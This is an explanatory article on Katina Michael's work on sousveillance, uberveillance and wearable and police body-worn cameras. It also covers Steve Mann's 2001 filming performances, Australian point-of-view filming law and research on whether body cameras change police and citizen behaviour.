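# Katina Michael on drones, body-worn cameras and sousveillance

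## Who Katina Michael is and what sousveillance means

Katina Michael is an Australian scholar who studies the social, legal and ethical effects of new technology. Since the 2000s she has written, often with co-authors, about location tracking, microchip implants, police cameras, wearable recording and drones. Much of her work on cameras concerns sousveillance, a term coined by Steve Mann, an engineer at the University of Toronto. It means watching from below, where ordinary people do the recording, often with a device they wear and often of people in authority. Surveillance, the older word, means watching from above, by an organisation or authority that oversees the people it watches. The distinction is harder to draw when a police officer and the person under arrest can both wear a camera.

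Before moving to academia, Michael worked as a systems analyst for OTIS Elevator Company and Andersen Consulting, and then as an engineer for the telecommunications vendor Nortel Networks from 1996 to 2001. According to her Arizona State University staff profile, *Katina Michael*, she joined the University of Wollongong in New South Wales in 2002 and later became associate dean international there. She completed a doctorate at Wollongong in 2003 and a master's degree in transnational crime prevention from its law faculty in 2009. Her master's thesis was on a European Court of Human Rights ruling against the British policy of keeping innocent people's fingerprints and DNA. According to the Social Cyber Institute, of which she is a director, she held a joint professorship at Arizona State University from 2018 to 2024.

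The Arizona profile still describes her as a professor there, but she has moved to the University of Sydney Business School. Technology and Society's *Katina Michael Biography and Abstracts* (May 2026) lists her as the school's professor of Strategy, Innovation and Technology and the first director of its MBA in technology and digital strategy. The University of Sydney's *MBA (Technology and Digital Strategy) Webinar* (2026), a notice for an August event, names her in the same role.

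Alongside these posts she edited journals for the IEEE, the engineers' professional body. She ran *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* from 2011 (the Arizona profile says 2012) to 2017, and was founding editor of *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society* from 2020 to 2025. In 2015 she also edited an issue of *IEEE Consumer Electronics Magazine* titled "Little Brother is Watching". She has written with Mann, though she would limit the wearable cameras he defends. *The changing ethics of mediated looking* (Ferenbok, Mann and Michael, 2016) examined how wearable devices such as the Digital Eye Glass alter power relations when people document and present themselves.

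### The performances of 2001

In *Sousveillance* (2003), Mann, Nolan and Wellman started from the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates cannot tell whether a guard is watching and so behave as if one always is. They argued that cameras in shops and streets extend this arrangement to the general public. They proposed to invert it by giving individuals the same tools, and called this sousveillance, from the French *sous* (below) and *veiller* (to watch). They considered privacy regulation a poor substitute, since a rule limiting how long a shop keeps its footage still leaves the customer with none.

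Their method came from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who deliberately broke everyday norms to expose them. Many large stores film their customers but do not want customers to film them. The authors had never seen a sign forbidding it, so the prohibition became apparent only when somebody tried. Mann and his students tried filming in five performances in 2001, in a shopping district of a large English-Canadian city, wearing computers, cameras and displays that Mann had invented.

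The first two performances began on the street. The wearer projected live video of passers-by onto the ground, at first from a visible camera and then from a hidden one. People mostly enjoyed it. When the projection included a web address ending in ".com", they took it for marketing and asked what the wearer was selling. They rarely objected to appearing in an advertisement, but responded less well to artistic or satirical messages. The mood became less playful when the wearer walked into shopping malls, where objections grew with the amount of surveillance already in place, whatever the projection showed.

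The third performance made the photography obvious. A consumer camera on the wearer's head clicked and flashed every 19 seconds, and the picture appeared on the ground. Shop staff and guards often objected, and their reaction depended on the wearer's excuse. If he refused to stop ("will not"), the quarrel escalated. If he claimed that a contract required the pictures ("may not" stop), they responded neutrally. If he could not stop, because the device had no controls or was screwed to a frame on his head, they usually accepted it. In another version, the wearer complained loudly through a headset to a supposed boss that people seemed to be objecting, and the hostility disappeared.

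For the fourth performance, the wearers first went into shops with hidden cameras and asked staff about the dark domes on the ceiling. Staff in one shop said the domes were temperature sensors, and a record-store owner said his were light fixtures. The wearers then came back and played the recordings to the staff. In the fifth, they presented similar wearable domes as fashion goods, with a glossy corporate brochure. On one occasion, a series of people entered a shop wearing larger and larger domes until somebody complained. Staff tended to pass responsibility upwards. Some department-store managers posed as clerks and told the wearer to ask the manager; managers cited head office, and head offices cited their insurers.

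Mann and colleagues concluded that ordinary people often accept a camera held by another ordinary person, while staff whose job is to watch customers generally do not let customers watch them. They had expected staff to mind the challenge to their authority more than the pictures. The scale of excuses fits that expectation, since a photograph shows as much of a guard's face whether the photographer is acting under orders or in defiance. It also fits a more ordinary explanation, that a guard may see no point in giving orders to a man with a camera screwed to his head.

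This evidence is suggestive at best. Mann designed the performances and took part in them, and although hundreds of people watched or joined in, the authors don't count the shops they entered or the staff who objected. They conclude that acceptance came only in the fourth performance, which doesn't fit well with their report that most guards in the third gave way once the wearer disclaimed control. They thought Canadians might defer to authority more readily than Americans and wanted to see the work repeated in other cultures. The performances establish that some of these places had an unwritten rule against filming back and that a claim of higher orders could soften it, but the paper doesn't show how common either was.

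The authors were also unsure whether sousveillance would free anyone. They wrote that if everybody records everybody, the practice may "only serve the ends of the existing dominant power structure", because it makes monitoring routine and data easy to get.

### Below in power, or below in position

"Below" has two meanings here, and arguments about wearable cameras often switch between them. It can refer to power, as when a shopper films a guard or a citizen films a police officer. It can also refer to position, so that sousveillance is any recording from human level, by a camera on a person rather than on a building or pole, whoever is in the picture. A father who wears a camera during a day at the beach practises sousveillance only in the positional sense.

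The 2003 paper mainly uses the power sense. It uses a separate word, coveillance, for watching between equals, such as one citizen observing another. Mann and others have since also defined sousveillance by where the camera sits, and the *Oxford English Dictionary* now covers both the recording of authorities and the general recording of everyday life. This looseness matters because the case for filming a police officer rests on the officer's power over other people, so it does not carry over to filming the strangers on the father's beach.

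### Four words for watching

Surveillance is an ordinary word of French origin, from which the Australian privacy scholar Roger Clarke coined "dataveillance". In *Roger Clarke's Dataveillance and Information Privacy Home-Page*, Clarke (1995) defines surveillance as the systematic investigation or monitoring of people's actions or communications. This definition covers monitoring in any direction, so a group of citizens who systematically monitored a police station would also be conducting surveillance. Mann's contrast between surveillance and sousveillance works only if surveillance means monitoring from above.

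Clarke contracted "data surveillance" to "dataveillance" in 1986. It means the systematic use of personal data systems to investigate or monitor people. His point was largely that reading someone's data trail costs much less than following them around, so organisations can monitor far more people. The *Oxford English Dictionary* has found two earlier uses of the word, which Clarke had not known about. He still claims credit for it because nobody cited them.

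M.G. Michael, Katina Michael's frequent co-author, came up with the word "uberveillance". In *Introduction*, a chapter on the word's "birth", he traces it to a guest lecture he gave at Wollongong in May 2006, when a student doing an honours project with Katina Michael asked where all this surveillance was heading. *A Note on Überveillance / A Note on Uberveillance* (Michael and Michael, 2024), which the Wollongong repository posted that year, describes uberveillance as round-the-clock electronic surveillance that is "always on" and "always with you", because in its ultimate form the technology sits inside the human body. *Vote 1 uberveillance* (McIlwain, Michael and Michael, 2009) reported the dictionary definition when the word was in the running for the Macquarie Dictionary's word of the year. That definition also requires technology that can put surveillance devices in the body.

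The meaning of uberveillance has since broadened. CSPO's *Rethinking Law and Order* (2018), the announcement of a seminar that Katina Michael gave in Washington for a science-policy centre at Arizona State University, applies the term to knowing, with some predictability, where a person is and with whom. An ordinary smartphone can supply that information. The broader meaning keeps the core idea of constant monitoring that joins identity, location and time, but drops the implant that made the original so alarming. Sources also differ slightly on who coined the term. Clarke credits "Michael & Michael", while Katina Michael credits M.G. Michael alone.

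She does so in Michael (2015), in *Wearables and Lifelogging*, where she also says that a plenary paper she and M.G. Michael gave in 2009 was the first time anyone considered all four terms together at a public gathering. *Teaching ICT Ethics Using Wearable Computing* (Michael and Michael, 2009) records that talk, under a slightly different title from the one she gives. They delivered it on 19 June 2009 at the Australian Point of View Technologies Conference. Point-of-view technology means a camera on the head or body that records roughly what the wearer faces. The claim to be first is Michael's own, and it is narrow, since two years earlier they had edited a book with both dataveillance and uberveillance in its title.

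She joined the four to describe a range of views, from the satellite down to the embedded sensor, and to ask how being under a closed-circuit camera, watching another person and watching oneself differ. Watching oneself here means lifelogging, the continuous recording of one's own daily life with worn devices.

### One arrest, four cameras

Suppose police arrest a man on a busy street. The officer's body-worn camera is running, a bystander is filming with a phone, a passer-by is wearing a lifelogging camera that takes pictures automatically, and a police drone is hovering overhead. Which of these four devices count as watching from "below" depends on which of the two senses of the word is used.

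| Camera | Sorted by power | Sorted by position |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's body-worn camera | Surveillance | Sousveillance |
| Bystander's phone | Sousveillance of the officer, coveillance of the arrested man | Sousveillance |
| Passer-by's lifelogging camera | Sousveillance of the officer, coveillance of everyone else | Sousveillance |
| Police drone | Surveillance | Surveillance |

A police drone is easy to classify as surveillance because it films from above and the police control it. The same drone is harder to classify when a bystander flies it, because the view still comes from above but the operator has no authority over anyone.

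The phone comes closest to what Mann and colleagues had in mind. Their best-known example was George Holliday, the Los Angeles resident whose videotape of police officers beating Rodney King led to a trial of the officers. But a phone that records an officer's conduct also records the man on the ground, who has no power over the bystander and may not want the video to exist.

Neither "surveillance" nor "sousveillance" quite fits a police officer's body-worn camera. Its position on the body makes it sousveillance, but that word describes watching the powerful, and the camera belongs to the police department. It is surveillance if the test is who holds power, since the officer is recording the man being arrested, but the microphone picks up the officer as well. A supervisor can later use the recording to oversee the officer, and a defence lawyer who obtains it can help the arrested man examine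 the officer's conduct. Who is being watched therefore depends on who can get the footage, even though the camera points the same way throughout. The two Michaels applied the word sousveillance to this kind of recording at a policing workshop in 2012.

The lifelogging camera raises a different difficulty, because its wearer may photograph an arrest without intending to and not learn until the evening that she has the pictures. Mann and colleagues allowed for luck when they called Holliday's tape "serendipitous and fortuitous sousveillance", but Holliday chose to film the police and the lifelogger did not. She resembles the wearer who "cannot" stop, so if police react as the shop guards did, they would object less to her camera than to a phone that a bystander is pointing at them. The performances did not test how police react.

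None of the four recordings is clearly dataveillance at first, but each becomes dataveillance if the police run the faces or number plates in it through their databases. That step has become quicker. Clarke observes that by about 2010 most data was digital from the start, so video and written records shared a common form. He now also uses the term "digiveillance".

Uberveillance in the 2006 sense does not apply, because nobody in the street has a device under the skin or is watched around the clock. It might apply in the 2018 sense. If investigators collect all four recordings and match up their times and locations, they can establish where the arrested man was and who stood near him. They can do the same for the bystander and the lifelogger, whose own pictures would help to place them there.

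## Police and citizens filming each other, 2012 to 2026

On 22 February 2012, Katina and M.G. Michael held a workshop at Sydney University on what happens to policing when officers and the public both carry cameras. In *Sousveillance and the Social Implications of Point of View Technologies*, Michael and Michael (2012) set out the argument in the workshop's abstract, starting with the police. In-car and body-worn recorders were already producing evidence for the courts, and supporters credited them with raising convictions and defeating false claims by defendants. The Michaels reported these claims without endorsing them.

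Smartphones with cameras and satellite positioning had meanwhile given the public much the same ability to record, and social networks let people share the results. During the Vancouver and London riots of 2011, police, protesters, perpetrators and bystanders made thousands of images and videos. Phone companies promised to help the police as far as regulations allowed, and the police asked citizens to send in their recordings.

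The Michaels concluded that community policing had been "turned on its head". Community policing used to mean a strategy that officers followed in particular neighbourhoods, but now the general public did some of the policing. They also said police might combine crowd-sourced video with identity and location data and criminalise people in real time. Because covert devices were also spreading, they wanted existing laws and practices re-evaluated.

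During the riots, the public took over some of the evidence gathering but not policing itself, since the police still decided whose face to look for and whom to arrest. Not all of the footage was sousveillance in the sense of watching the powerful, because a bystander who filmed a looter and sent the video to the police was helping the authorities watch an equal.

### What Australian law allowed

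Roger Clarke, the privacy scholar who coined "dataveillance", surveyed the law for the workshop in *The Regulation of Point-of-View Surveillance* (2012). He warned that he was not a lawyer and that his draft was "riddled with legal imprecisions". Clarke (2014) revised it for *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, whose website reposted it in 2017 as *Regulation of Point of View Surveillance*. The 2017 repost describes the law as it stood in 2014.

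Clarke found no general ban on filming people in public anywhere in Australia. Inside buildings, the answer depended on the state or territory.

| Jurisdiction | Filming inside a building | Filming in a public place |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria, Western Australia, Northern Territory | Probably unlawful if the activity was private | Unlawful only if the person had a strong case for expecting not to be observed or recorded |
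| New South Wales | Probably unlawful if the activity was private; the rule also covered vehicles | Unlawful only for a few defined "private acts" that the person reasonably expected to be private |
| Queensland | Unlawful without consent, but only for a few defined private acts and places | Generally lawful, apart from voyeuristic recording |
| South Australia, Tasmania, Australian Capital Territory | No general ban on images | No general ban on images |

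An activity was private if the people involved would reasonably expect that nobody else could see it and would not want anyone else to. The ban might not apply to participants, so filming one's own sexual encounter might have been legal even without the partner's consent, although it was illegal for an outsider to film the same encounter.

A bystander could therefore film an arrest in the street almost anywhere in the country. In South Australia, Tasmania and the Australian Capital Territory, recording sound was legally riskier than recording images, because old listening-device laws generally prohibited recording other people's sounds, with various exceptions. Occupiers could forbid filming on their own land but usually could not stop anyone filming it from outside. Government agencies and companies sometimes acted as though they could, but according to Clarke they could seldom name a law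 that gave them that power. He also found it unclear whether the law prevented anyone from using a recording made against an occupier's wishes.

Police had much more freedom to use surveillance devices. Under the federal Surveillance Devices Act, agencies could choose which judge or tribunal member from a set panel to ask for a warrant, and could issue their own warrants in an emergency. They could film in public places without a warrant, as long as they did not enter premises without permission or interfere with a vehicle or object. The Act did not appear to cover the use of these devices by anyone else.

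New South Wales police could also take the public's cameras away. Since 2002, they had been able to grant themselves special powers during what they considered a public disorder, including powers to search people without a warrant and seize their phones. From 2007 they could seize any object if doing so would help control the disorder. The Michaels had seen the public's cameras take on a policing role during riots, but in a Sydney riot the police could have confiscated those cameras. Clarke regarded the safeguards on these powers as very weak.

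But he did not always side with people who filmed. A person who objected to being filmed by a stranger had only a few narrow civil claims, such as trespass or harassment, and risked being charged with assault or property damage if they resisted. The person filming had far more legal protection, even when behaving unreasonably.

Clarke expressed more concern about protest than the Michaels did in their abstract. A police command centre could run synchronised video from many officers' cameras, and the organisers of a demonstration could do the same with protesters' phones. But the police could also use location tracking and intercepted communications, perhaps to stop a demonstration before it began or to work out afterwards who knew whom. In the month of the workshop, the New South Wales government introduced a bill extending the crime of "consorting" with convicted people to electronic contact.

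Clarke proposed that lawmakers justify any surveillance power with evidence, publish enough information for a real debate, keep the intrusion proportionate, reduce unavoidable harm, require judicial warrants and punish breaches. He complained that parliaments had mostly ignored earlier recommendations from several law reform bodies. His survey supports the Michaels' call for a legal review better than the riots do, because he identified rules that conflicted between states and powers that only one side held.

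### Michael's essays of 2014 and 2015

Katina Michael returned to the subject as sole author of two short pieces with almost the same subtitle. *Redefining Surveillance* (Michael, 2014) begins with the police, who have long used covert recorders to gather intelligence or evidence against suspects. At first, closed-circuit television still depended on an officer to watch the screen, catch the offender in the act and later testify in court as an eyewitness. Recorders with their own storage then spread to banks and shops, and by the 2010s ordinary citizens could buy, over the counter or online, equipment that had once required special clearance.

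The later piece, Michael's *Sousveillance: Implications for Privacy, Security, Trust, and the Law* (2015), shares the earlier one's main concerns but starts with the individual's camera rather than the institution's. Michael took the term "point of view" from film, where it means showing a scene through a character's eyes, and used Steve Mann's definition of sousveillance as recording from a portable device whose wearer takes part in the activity.

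The account of closed-circuit television helps explain how evidence in court changed. A live camera extended what a witness could see, but a stored recording can be checked against what the witness says. Mann's definition of sousveillance, as recording by someone taking part in the activity, is less helpful for deciding who should be allowed to record. It is close to the test that some Australian states used for private activities, but it makes the arresting officer's camera a tool of sousveillance, because the officer takes part in the arrest. The positional sense of "below" has the same problem.

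### The officer's point of view

Ben Brucato, who studied American groups that film the police, came to the opposite conclusion. He argued that police cameras work as "counter-sousveillance" because they give officers their own recordings to set against the public's.

His argument depends on *Graham v. Connor* (1989), in which the US Supreme Court ruled that courts must judge an officer's use of force from the standpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight and with allowance for split-second decisions. A camera on the officer's head or chest shows something close to that view, while a bystander's phone shows the scene from outside. Taser cited the case when marketing its Axon Flex camera, and asked police whether they wanted a third party's video to decide how people judged their actions. Officers could also watch their footage before writing a report, which let them describe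 the event in terms that fitted both the video and the law.

On 1 December 2014, President Obama announced $263 million in federal funding for police body cameras and training, according to *Developments in the Law* in the *Harvard Law Review*. Two days later, a grand jury declined to indict the New York officer involved in Eric Garner's death, although the killing had been filmed. Reformers had hoped recordings would remove the ambiguity from such cases.

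There is some support for the idea that viewers side with the person wearing the camera. The blog post *The inadvertent cinematography of police body cameras* quotes a Professor Stoughton, who calls the effect "camera perspective bias". Camera footage also differs from what the wearer sees. *Technology and Operational Safety* (2017), an article on police point-of-view cameras, warns that investigators can make mistakes if they do not understand the difference. Such mistakes can hurt the officer too, for instance if the camera records a detail that the officer missed.

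Brucato's evidence is better on why police wanted cameras than on what the cameras did. He relied largely on marketing and on statements by early users, such as a Minnesota police chief who said the system was about "catching all the great things" his officers did. One of his own examples counts against his argument, because helmet cameras worn by Albuquerque police in March 2014 recorded officers killing James Boyd, a homeless man. The argument also depends on an American ruling, so it does not apply directly to Australia.

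The objection has since come to apply to written police reports as well. Techdirt's *body cameras* pages described in July 2026 how Taser, now called Axon, sells a program named Draft One that uses AI to write police reports from body-camera audio, so the written account, like the video, starts from a recording made by the officer's camera.

Steve Mann's response to police cameras was to propose that citizens wear cameras too. *An open carry movement for wearable cameras*, published on the website of the law firm Warner Norcross + Judd, presents an argument that its contributor made jointly with Mann. They argue that police cameras are only "half the solution", because if only the police record, they hold more of the information and therefore more of the power.

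### What the trials found

In 2012 the Michaels mentioned two benefits of body-worn cameras, more convictions and fewer false complaints. Participants in the American debate soon added a third, less use of force. Police bought the cameras before anyone knew whether they delivered any of these benefits. Lum, Stoltz and colleagues noted in *Research on body-worn cameras* (2019) that almost a third of American police agencies had used them by 2013, and that an earlier reviewer could find only five evaluations.

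The best-known early trial took place in Rialto, California, in 2012. The police chief, Tony Farrar, worked with Barak Ariel of Cambridge University and randomly chose the shifts on which officers would wear cameras. Officers used force about half as often on those shifts, and complaints fell to roughly a tenth of the previous year's number.

Brucato pointed out that the setting was unusual. Farrar commanded the 66 officers he was studying and oversaw the handling of complaints, and the city was considering closing the department, so every officer had a reason to behave well. Use of force also fell on shifts without cameras. Farrar attributed that to a lingering effect of wearing them, but the threat of closure would also explain it. Brandon University's *News media coverage of police Body Worn Cameras*, a summary of Christopher Schneider's research on press coverage of Rialto, suggests that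 more transparency could reduce public suspicion of police influence over findings.

Larger studies did not repeat the result. *Wearing Body Cameras Increases Assaults Against Officers* (2016) combined ten randomised tests from several countries and found no reduction in police use of force, but an increase in assaults on officers. Lum and colleagues reviewed about 70 studies available by June 2018, including 14 randomised experiments on officers' behaviour. Officers with cameras mostly received fewer complaints, but the review found no consistent effect on most other behaviour by police or citizens.

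A later review by Lum and others, *Body-Worn Cameras' Effects on Police Officers and Citizen Behavior* (2020), pooled 30 studies. It is the main basis for *Body-worn cameras* (2021), an evidence summary by the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, which updated it on 1 October 2026. The review found that complaints were 17% lower for officers with cameras, a statistically significant difference, but found no significant effect on arrests or on assaults against officers. An earlier version of the College's summary put the increase in assaults at 15.9% across 15 studies, too uncertain to rule out chance, so the 2016 warning about assaults looks weaker than its title suggests.

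The evidence on convictions comes mainly from a 2023 review that the College of Policing added in the October update. It covered twelve studies, six from the United States, five from Britain and one from Australia. Charges, convictions and guilty pleas all rose slightly with cameras, but none of the increases was statistically significant. The studies with weaker designs found larger effects, but all of them concerned domestic violence, so nobody can tell whether cameras help more in such cases or the method exaggerated the benefit. In most of the studies, it was also unclear whether anyone had used the footage in court.

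An Australian randomised trial is closest to what the Sydney workshop was discussing, and its results were poor. CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras*, part of a US Justice Department register of evaluated programmes, rates the cameras in that trial as ineffective for increasing convictions and guilty pleas. It rates their effects on force and complaints as negative, meaning that both got worse. The one success was an increase in field interviews, in which officers stop and question people, which helps the police gather information but has no obvious benefit for the people questioned.

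The newest pooled estimate for American police comes from Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*. They combined 18 studies of reforms meant to reduce force and complaints, ten on body cameras and the rest on training and other policies. After reform, force was 11% lower (95% confidence interval from a 25% fall to a 5% rise) and complaints were 18% lower (from a 39% fall to a 12% rise). Neither change was statistically significant, and the estimates don't separate the effect of cameras from that of the other reforms.

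The complaints figure is close to the College's 17%, so a modest fall in complaints is the best-supported effect of police cameras. Officers may have behaved better, or people with a genuine grievance may have decided that they could not win against a video, so the fall does not show that the missing complaints were false. Brucato thought that police who set out to reduce complaints were avoiding scrutiny, and the number of complaints is not enough to decide between his explanation and the manufacturer's.

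Results may also depend on how willingly officers use the cameras. Jefferys and colleagues found a 31% reduction in force and complaints in the two studies where participation was voluntary, and no significant change in the ten where it was compulsory. However, two studies are very few, and the difference between the groups was not significant. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance, describing the 2020 review, reported that officers may use less force when departments limit their discretion over switching cameras on and off.

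Critics also point to the number of people American police kill. The advocacy group FWD.us cites 1,314 deaths in 2025, against 1,028 in 2014, before most large departments had cameras. The increase makes it hard to claim that cameras solved the problem, but it is not proof that they failed, because nobody knows how many people police would have killed without them.

### Footage that nobody makes or releases

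Body-worn cameras don't help citizens if officers leave them off or departments withhold the footage. In *How Police Have Undermined the Promise of Body Cameras*, Umansky and Farooq (2023) reported for the American newsroom ProPublica that departments routinely refuse to release footage, even when officers kill someone. Taxpayers had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the cameras, which promoters had presented as a revolution in transparency.

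Officers also still sometimes fail to switch their cameras on. *Suffolk officers fail to comply with body camera policies in increasing numbers* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that the Human Rights Commission in Suffolk County, New York, reviewed internal police investigations and found that officers had not followed the camera rules in more than half of them. The rate across all police encounters may be much lower, since investigations are not a sample of ordinary police work, but they are the cases in which someone is most likely to need the video.

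Some American officers still have no camera. *Lack of body cameras on ICE agents fuels more uncertainty* (Alvarez, Lybrand and Levenson, 2026) reported that the homeland security secretary promised to deploy cameras "rapidly" after federal immigration agents shot dead two US citizens in January 2026. In July, agents killed two men, one in Houston and one in Biddeford, Maine. None of the agents was wearing a camera, according to the R Street Institute's *Local Police Figured Out Body Cameras Years Ago. Why Hasn’t ICE?* (2026), and in Maine the closest thing to an objective record was grainy security-camera video. In October, *Federal Law Enforcement*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called on the immigration and border agencies to manage their camera programmes better.

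These shootings complicate Brucato's objection. A recording from the officer's side may favour the officer, but investigators in Biddeford would have learned more from such a recording than from the evidence they had. His objection is strongest where the police alone decide when to record and who may watch, and weaker where a court, a defence lawyer or an outside body can obtain the footage.

### Why the press preferred police cameras to Google Glass

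Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera and display, reached the public at about the same time as police cameras. Healey and Stephens (2017), in *Augmenting justice*, compared news coverage of the two. They found the response to Glass overwhelmingly negative and the response to police cameras positive, and they traced both responses to the same concern about power and privilege in the digital economy. On that reading, people accepted a camera that seemed to hold the powerful to account and disliked one that seemed to give its owner an advantage over everyone else.

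This explains the contrast better than privacy does. Police officers wear cameras into people's homes and record them at their worst moments, often when they are not free to walk away, whereas people can usually leave a café where somebody is wearing Glass. But the press judged police cameras by what it hoped they would do. Healey and Stephens thought the concern about power was well founded, but they also concluded from the coverage that technologists, policymakers and citizens all assumed the technology was inevitable and wholly beneficial. They looked for broad patterns and did not count articles by a repeatable scheme, so their study does not show how many journalists were sceptical of police cameras from the start.

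## Steve Mann's case for wearable cameras and the limits Michael sets, 2013 to 2026

Steve Mann was general chair and Katina Michael was programme chair of the IEEE International Symposium on Technology and Society, held in Toronto from 27 to 29 June 2013. According to the University of Toronto (2013), the theme was "Smart World: People as Sensors", and Mann gave the first keynote of the opening day, on surveillance and sousveillance.

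On arrival, the organisers gave every delegate a slip of paper warning that art installations and other devices might be photographing them continuously. The name tags had a pocket and a small plastic dome, so a delegate who added a smartphone and some software could record the meeting and post the pictures online. Some delegates called this "cool" and others "creepy". Bookman (2013), reporting for *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, noticed a related split between people most interested in the devices, especially the EyeTap glasses Mann had been developing for decades, and people who wanted to discuss the ethics of using them.

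The slip contained a notice about the cameras but no request for delegates' permission. The conference website carried the same notice, so anyone who objected could stay away, whereas a stranger who walks past a wearable camera in the street gets no notice.

### The shop that bans cameras

Mann's argument had changed since the 2003 paper on sousveillance, partly because of a visit to a McDonald's restaurant on 1 July 2012. By his account, three employees assaulted him for wearing his Digital Eye Glass, a computerised seeing aid, and claimed to be enforcing a privacy law that did not exist. Mann (2012) responded in *McVeillance*, coining the title word for installing surveillance cameras while forbidding other people to use their own cameras, magnifiers or smartphones. He pointed out that some shops ban cameras but print barcodes on their goods that customers need a camera to read.

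The charge of hypocrisy is a good answer to a shop that says it is protecting its customers' privacy, since the shop films those customers itself. It is weaker against other reasons for a ban, such as the fear that thieves will study the shop's security or that a competitor will copy its prices and displays. A shop can consistently hold those fears while running its own cameras.

Mann also tried to measure McVeillance by dividing the number of surveillance cameras in a place by the number of sousveillance cameras there. A restaurant with eight surveillance cameras and two customers carrying cameras scores four. The first row below is his example, and the other two apply his formula to different numbers.

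| Restaurant's cameras | Customers' cameras | Mann's ratio | Cameras that could film a customer who has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The last two restaurants are equally balanced by Mann's measure, but a customer without a camera faces four times as many lenses in one as in the other. The ratio compares the restaurant only with customers who record. It also doesn't account for whether the restaurant bans customers' cameras, so a restaurant that welcomed them but whose customers had mostly left theirs at home would score badly without being hypocritical.

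Mann would not necessarily see the higher total as a problem. He wrote that sousveillance is different from opposing surveillance, and that a person can consistently want more of both. He calls the two together "veillance."

### How watching from above might breed corruption

*McVeillance* also contains an argument for sousveillance that doesn't depend on shops. Mann reasoned that if a city puts cameras only on its east side, some crime will move west. If it puts them on every street, crime may instead move to people in higher positions, because the police and shopkeepers who do the watching escape much of the scrutiny. Adding a committee to oversee the police only moves the opportunity for crime to the committee. He concluded that people in lower positions must be able to watch those above them.

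He suggested two ways this could happen. Successful policing makes stolen goods scarcer and therefore more expensive, which could tempt people in better positions to steal. The cameras also give their operators new opportunities to commit crimes. As an example of the second, he cited a security guard at an Edinburgh tourist attraction who used closed-circuit television to follow a young cleaner and eventually sexually assaulted her. She said footage that could have proved the assault had gone missing.

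The Edinburgh case is evidence that people who control recordings can abuse them and may be able to lose them, which is also the main complaint about police body-worn cameras. It isn't evidence that surveillance moves crime up the ladder. Mann called it an oversimplification to say that surveillance causes corruption, and left measuring the effect to future research. The argument about prices is the weaker of the two, since a police officer who takes bribes or beats a suspect is not responding to the market in stolen goods.

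### Would sousveillance make people richer?

Mir Adnan Ali and Mann made a much more ambitious claim at the symposium. In *The inevitability of the transition from a surveillance-society to a veillance-society* (2013), they argued that societies which reject sousveillance will be poorer than those which accept it. They thought its widespread adoption was inevitable in the long run if social and technological trends continued.

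The legal philosopher John Danaher examined Ali and Mann's reasoning in a critique published by IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology. He explained the economic problem with David Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Each needs the other's help with the harvest, but the farmer whose corn ripens second expects no help once the first harvest is in. He therefore has no reason to help with the first, and both lose part of their crop. Trust can solve this problem, as can a legal system that enforces promises. In Danaher's reconstruction, Ali and Mann added that a person who records every negotiation can prove what the other side promised, so both sides can risk making more agreements.

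Danaher's main objection was that some agreements depend on taking a risk. Two chief executives negotiating a merger might each ask the other to switch off the recorder as a sign of good faith. Ali and Mann had accepted that recording would discourage some exchanges, but they expected these to be few because people would get used to worn cameras, as they had to closed-circuit television. Danaher considered this circular. People will get used to worn cameras only if the cameras become common. Ali and Mann expected that to happen because the cameras would be economically useful, but they won't be if too many people refuse to deal with anyone wearing one. Closed-circuit television didn't have this problem because its owners could impose it without asking.

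He then conceded that real markets are less free than the argument assumes. Worn cameras might spread because parties with more bargaining power insist on recording. That would support the prediction that the cameras are inevitable but undermine the moral case for them, because the weaker parties would have accepted cameras they did not want.

The hostile reception of Google Glass is some evidence for Danaher's side, since people who were used to security cameras were still uncomfortable with a camera on somebody's face. The evidence is limited, though, because Ali and Mann were writing about the long run.

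### What a camera reveals about its wearer

Katina and M.G. Michael published a reply to this enthusiasm five months after the symposium, in a computing ethics column titled *No Limits to Watching?* (Michael and Michael, 2013). The column starts from the way Mann learns about his own inventions. He calls this "existential learning", which means coming to understand a technology by living with it.

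Mann described his own experience of the practice in *Eye Am a Camera*, an essay for *Time*. For more than thirty years, he had chosen to learn about computing "by being" a computer and about photography by being a camera. Other students at his high school called him "Computer Steve". Early versions of his glass had parts permanently attached to him, including sensors under the skin, but he later reduced it to something that slides on and off like ordinary spectacles.

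Michael and Michael called such a wearer a "photoborg", a cyborg whose main purpose is to capture images. They thought the person and the technology merge in a photoborg. This makes the ethics harder than with an ordinary camera, which its owner picks up for a reason and then puts away. A wearer who records continuously doesn't have to decide to photograph a particular person, and so doesn't have to consider whether that person would mind.

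Learning by being also involves the people Mann's camera records, who have not volunteered. Mann can consent to experiments on himself, and he has acknowledged that thirty years of them, beginning in childhood, would go beyond a normal ethics review.

The Michaels' most original point was that worn devices also collect information about the wearer, whereas Mann describes the person with the camera as the watcher. A sleep monitor records how long someone spends in bed and how often they wake, and the Michaels thought these patterns could reveal insomnia, obsessive compulsive disorder, sexual activity, workaholism and even how well the person was likely to perform in a stressful job. Communications of the ACM, the computing magazine that ran the column, summed up the change as a move from knowing what people are doing, and where, to knowing who they are.

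Some of these inferences are weak, since many people sleep badly without being obsessive or overworked. But an employer who believed one could still refuse someone a job, so a weak inference may do as much damage as a sound one. A person who buys a device to watch one powerful organisation may also end up giving another a detailed record of their own life.

The outward-facing sensors also record bystanders, and can combine photographs and sound with the wearer's location, speed and direction. Michael and Michael thought bystanders would be as unaware of this as they are of a private investigator's hidden equipment. The comparison is useful because it doesn't depend on the wearer's motives. An investigator means to deceive and a lifelogger usually doesn't, but the people they record are equally unaware of it and so can neither consent nor refuse.

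In 2014 the Michaels and Christine Perakslis titled a chapter *Be Vigilant: There Are Limits to Veillance*, using Mann's neutral word for watching. Perakslis, Pitt and Michael (2014) raised a related concern in an article mainly about drones, warning that wearable devices could deprive people of the ability to create personae. Most people show different sides of themselves to employers and to friends, and a complete recording would make those differences harder to maintain.

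### The stranger who holds no power

Ali and Mann defined sousveillance as monitoring by somebody who is not in a position of authority over the person monitored. A customer who films a guard fits this definition, and so does a customer who films another customer, because the person filmed doesn't need to have authority.

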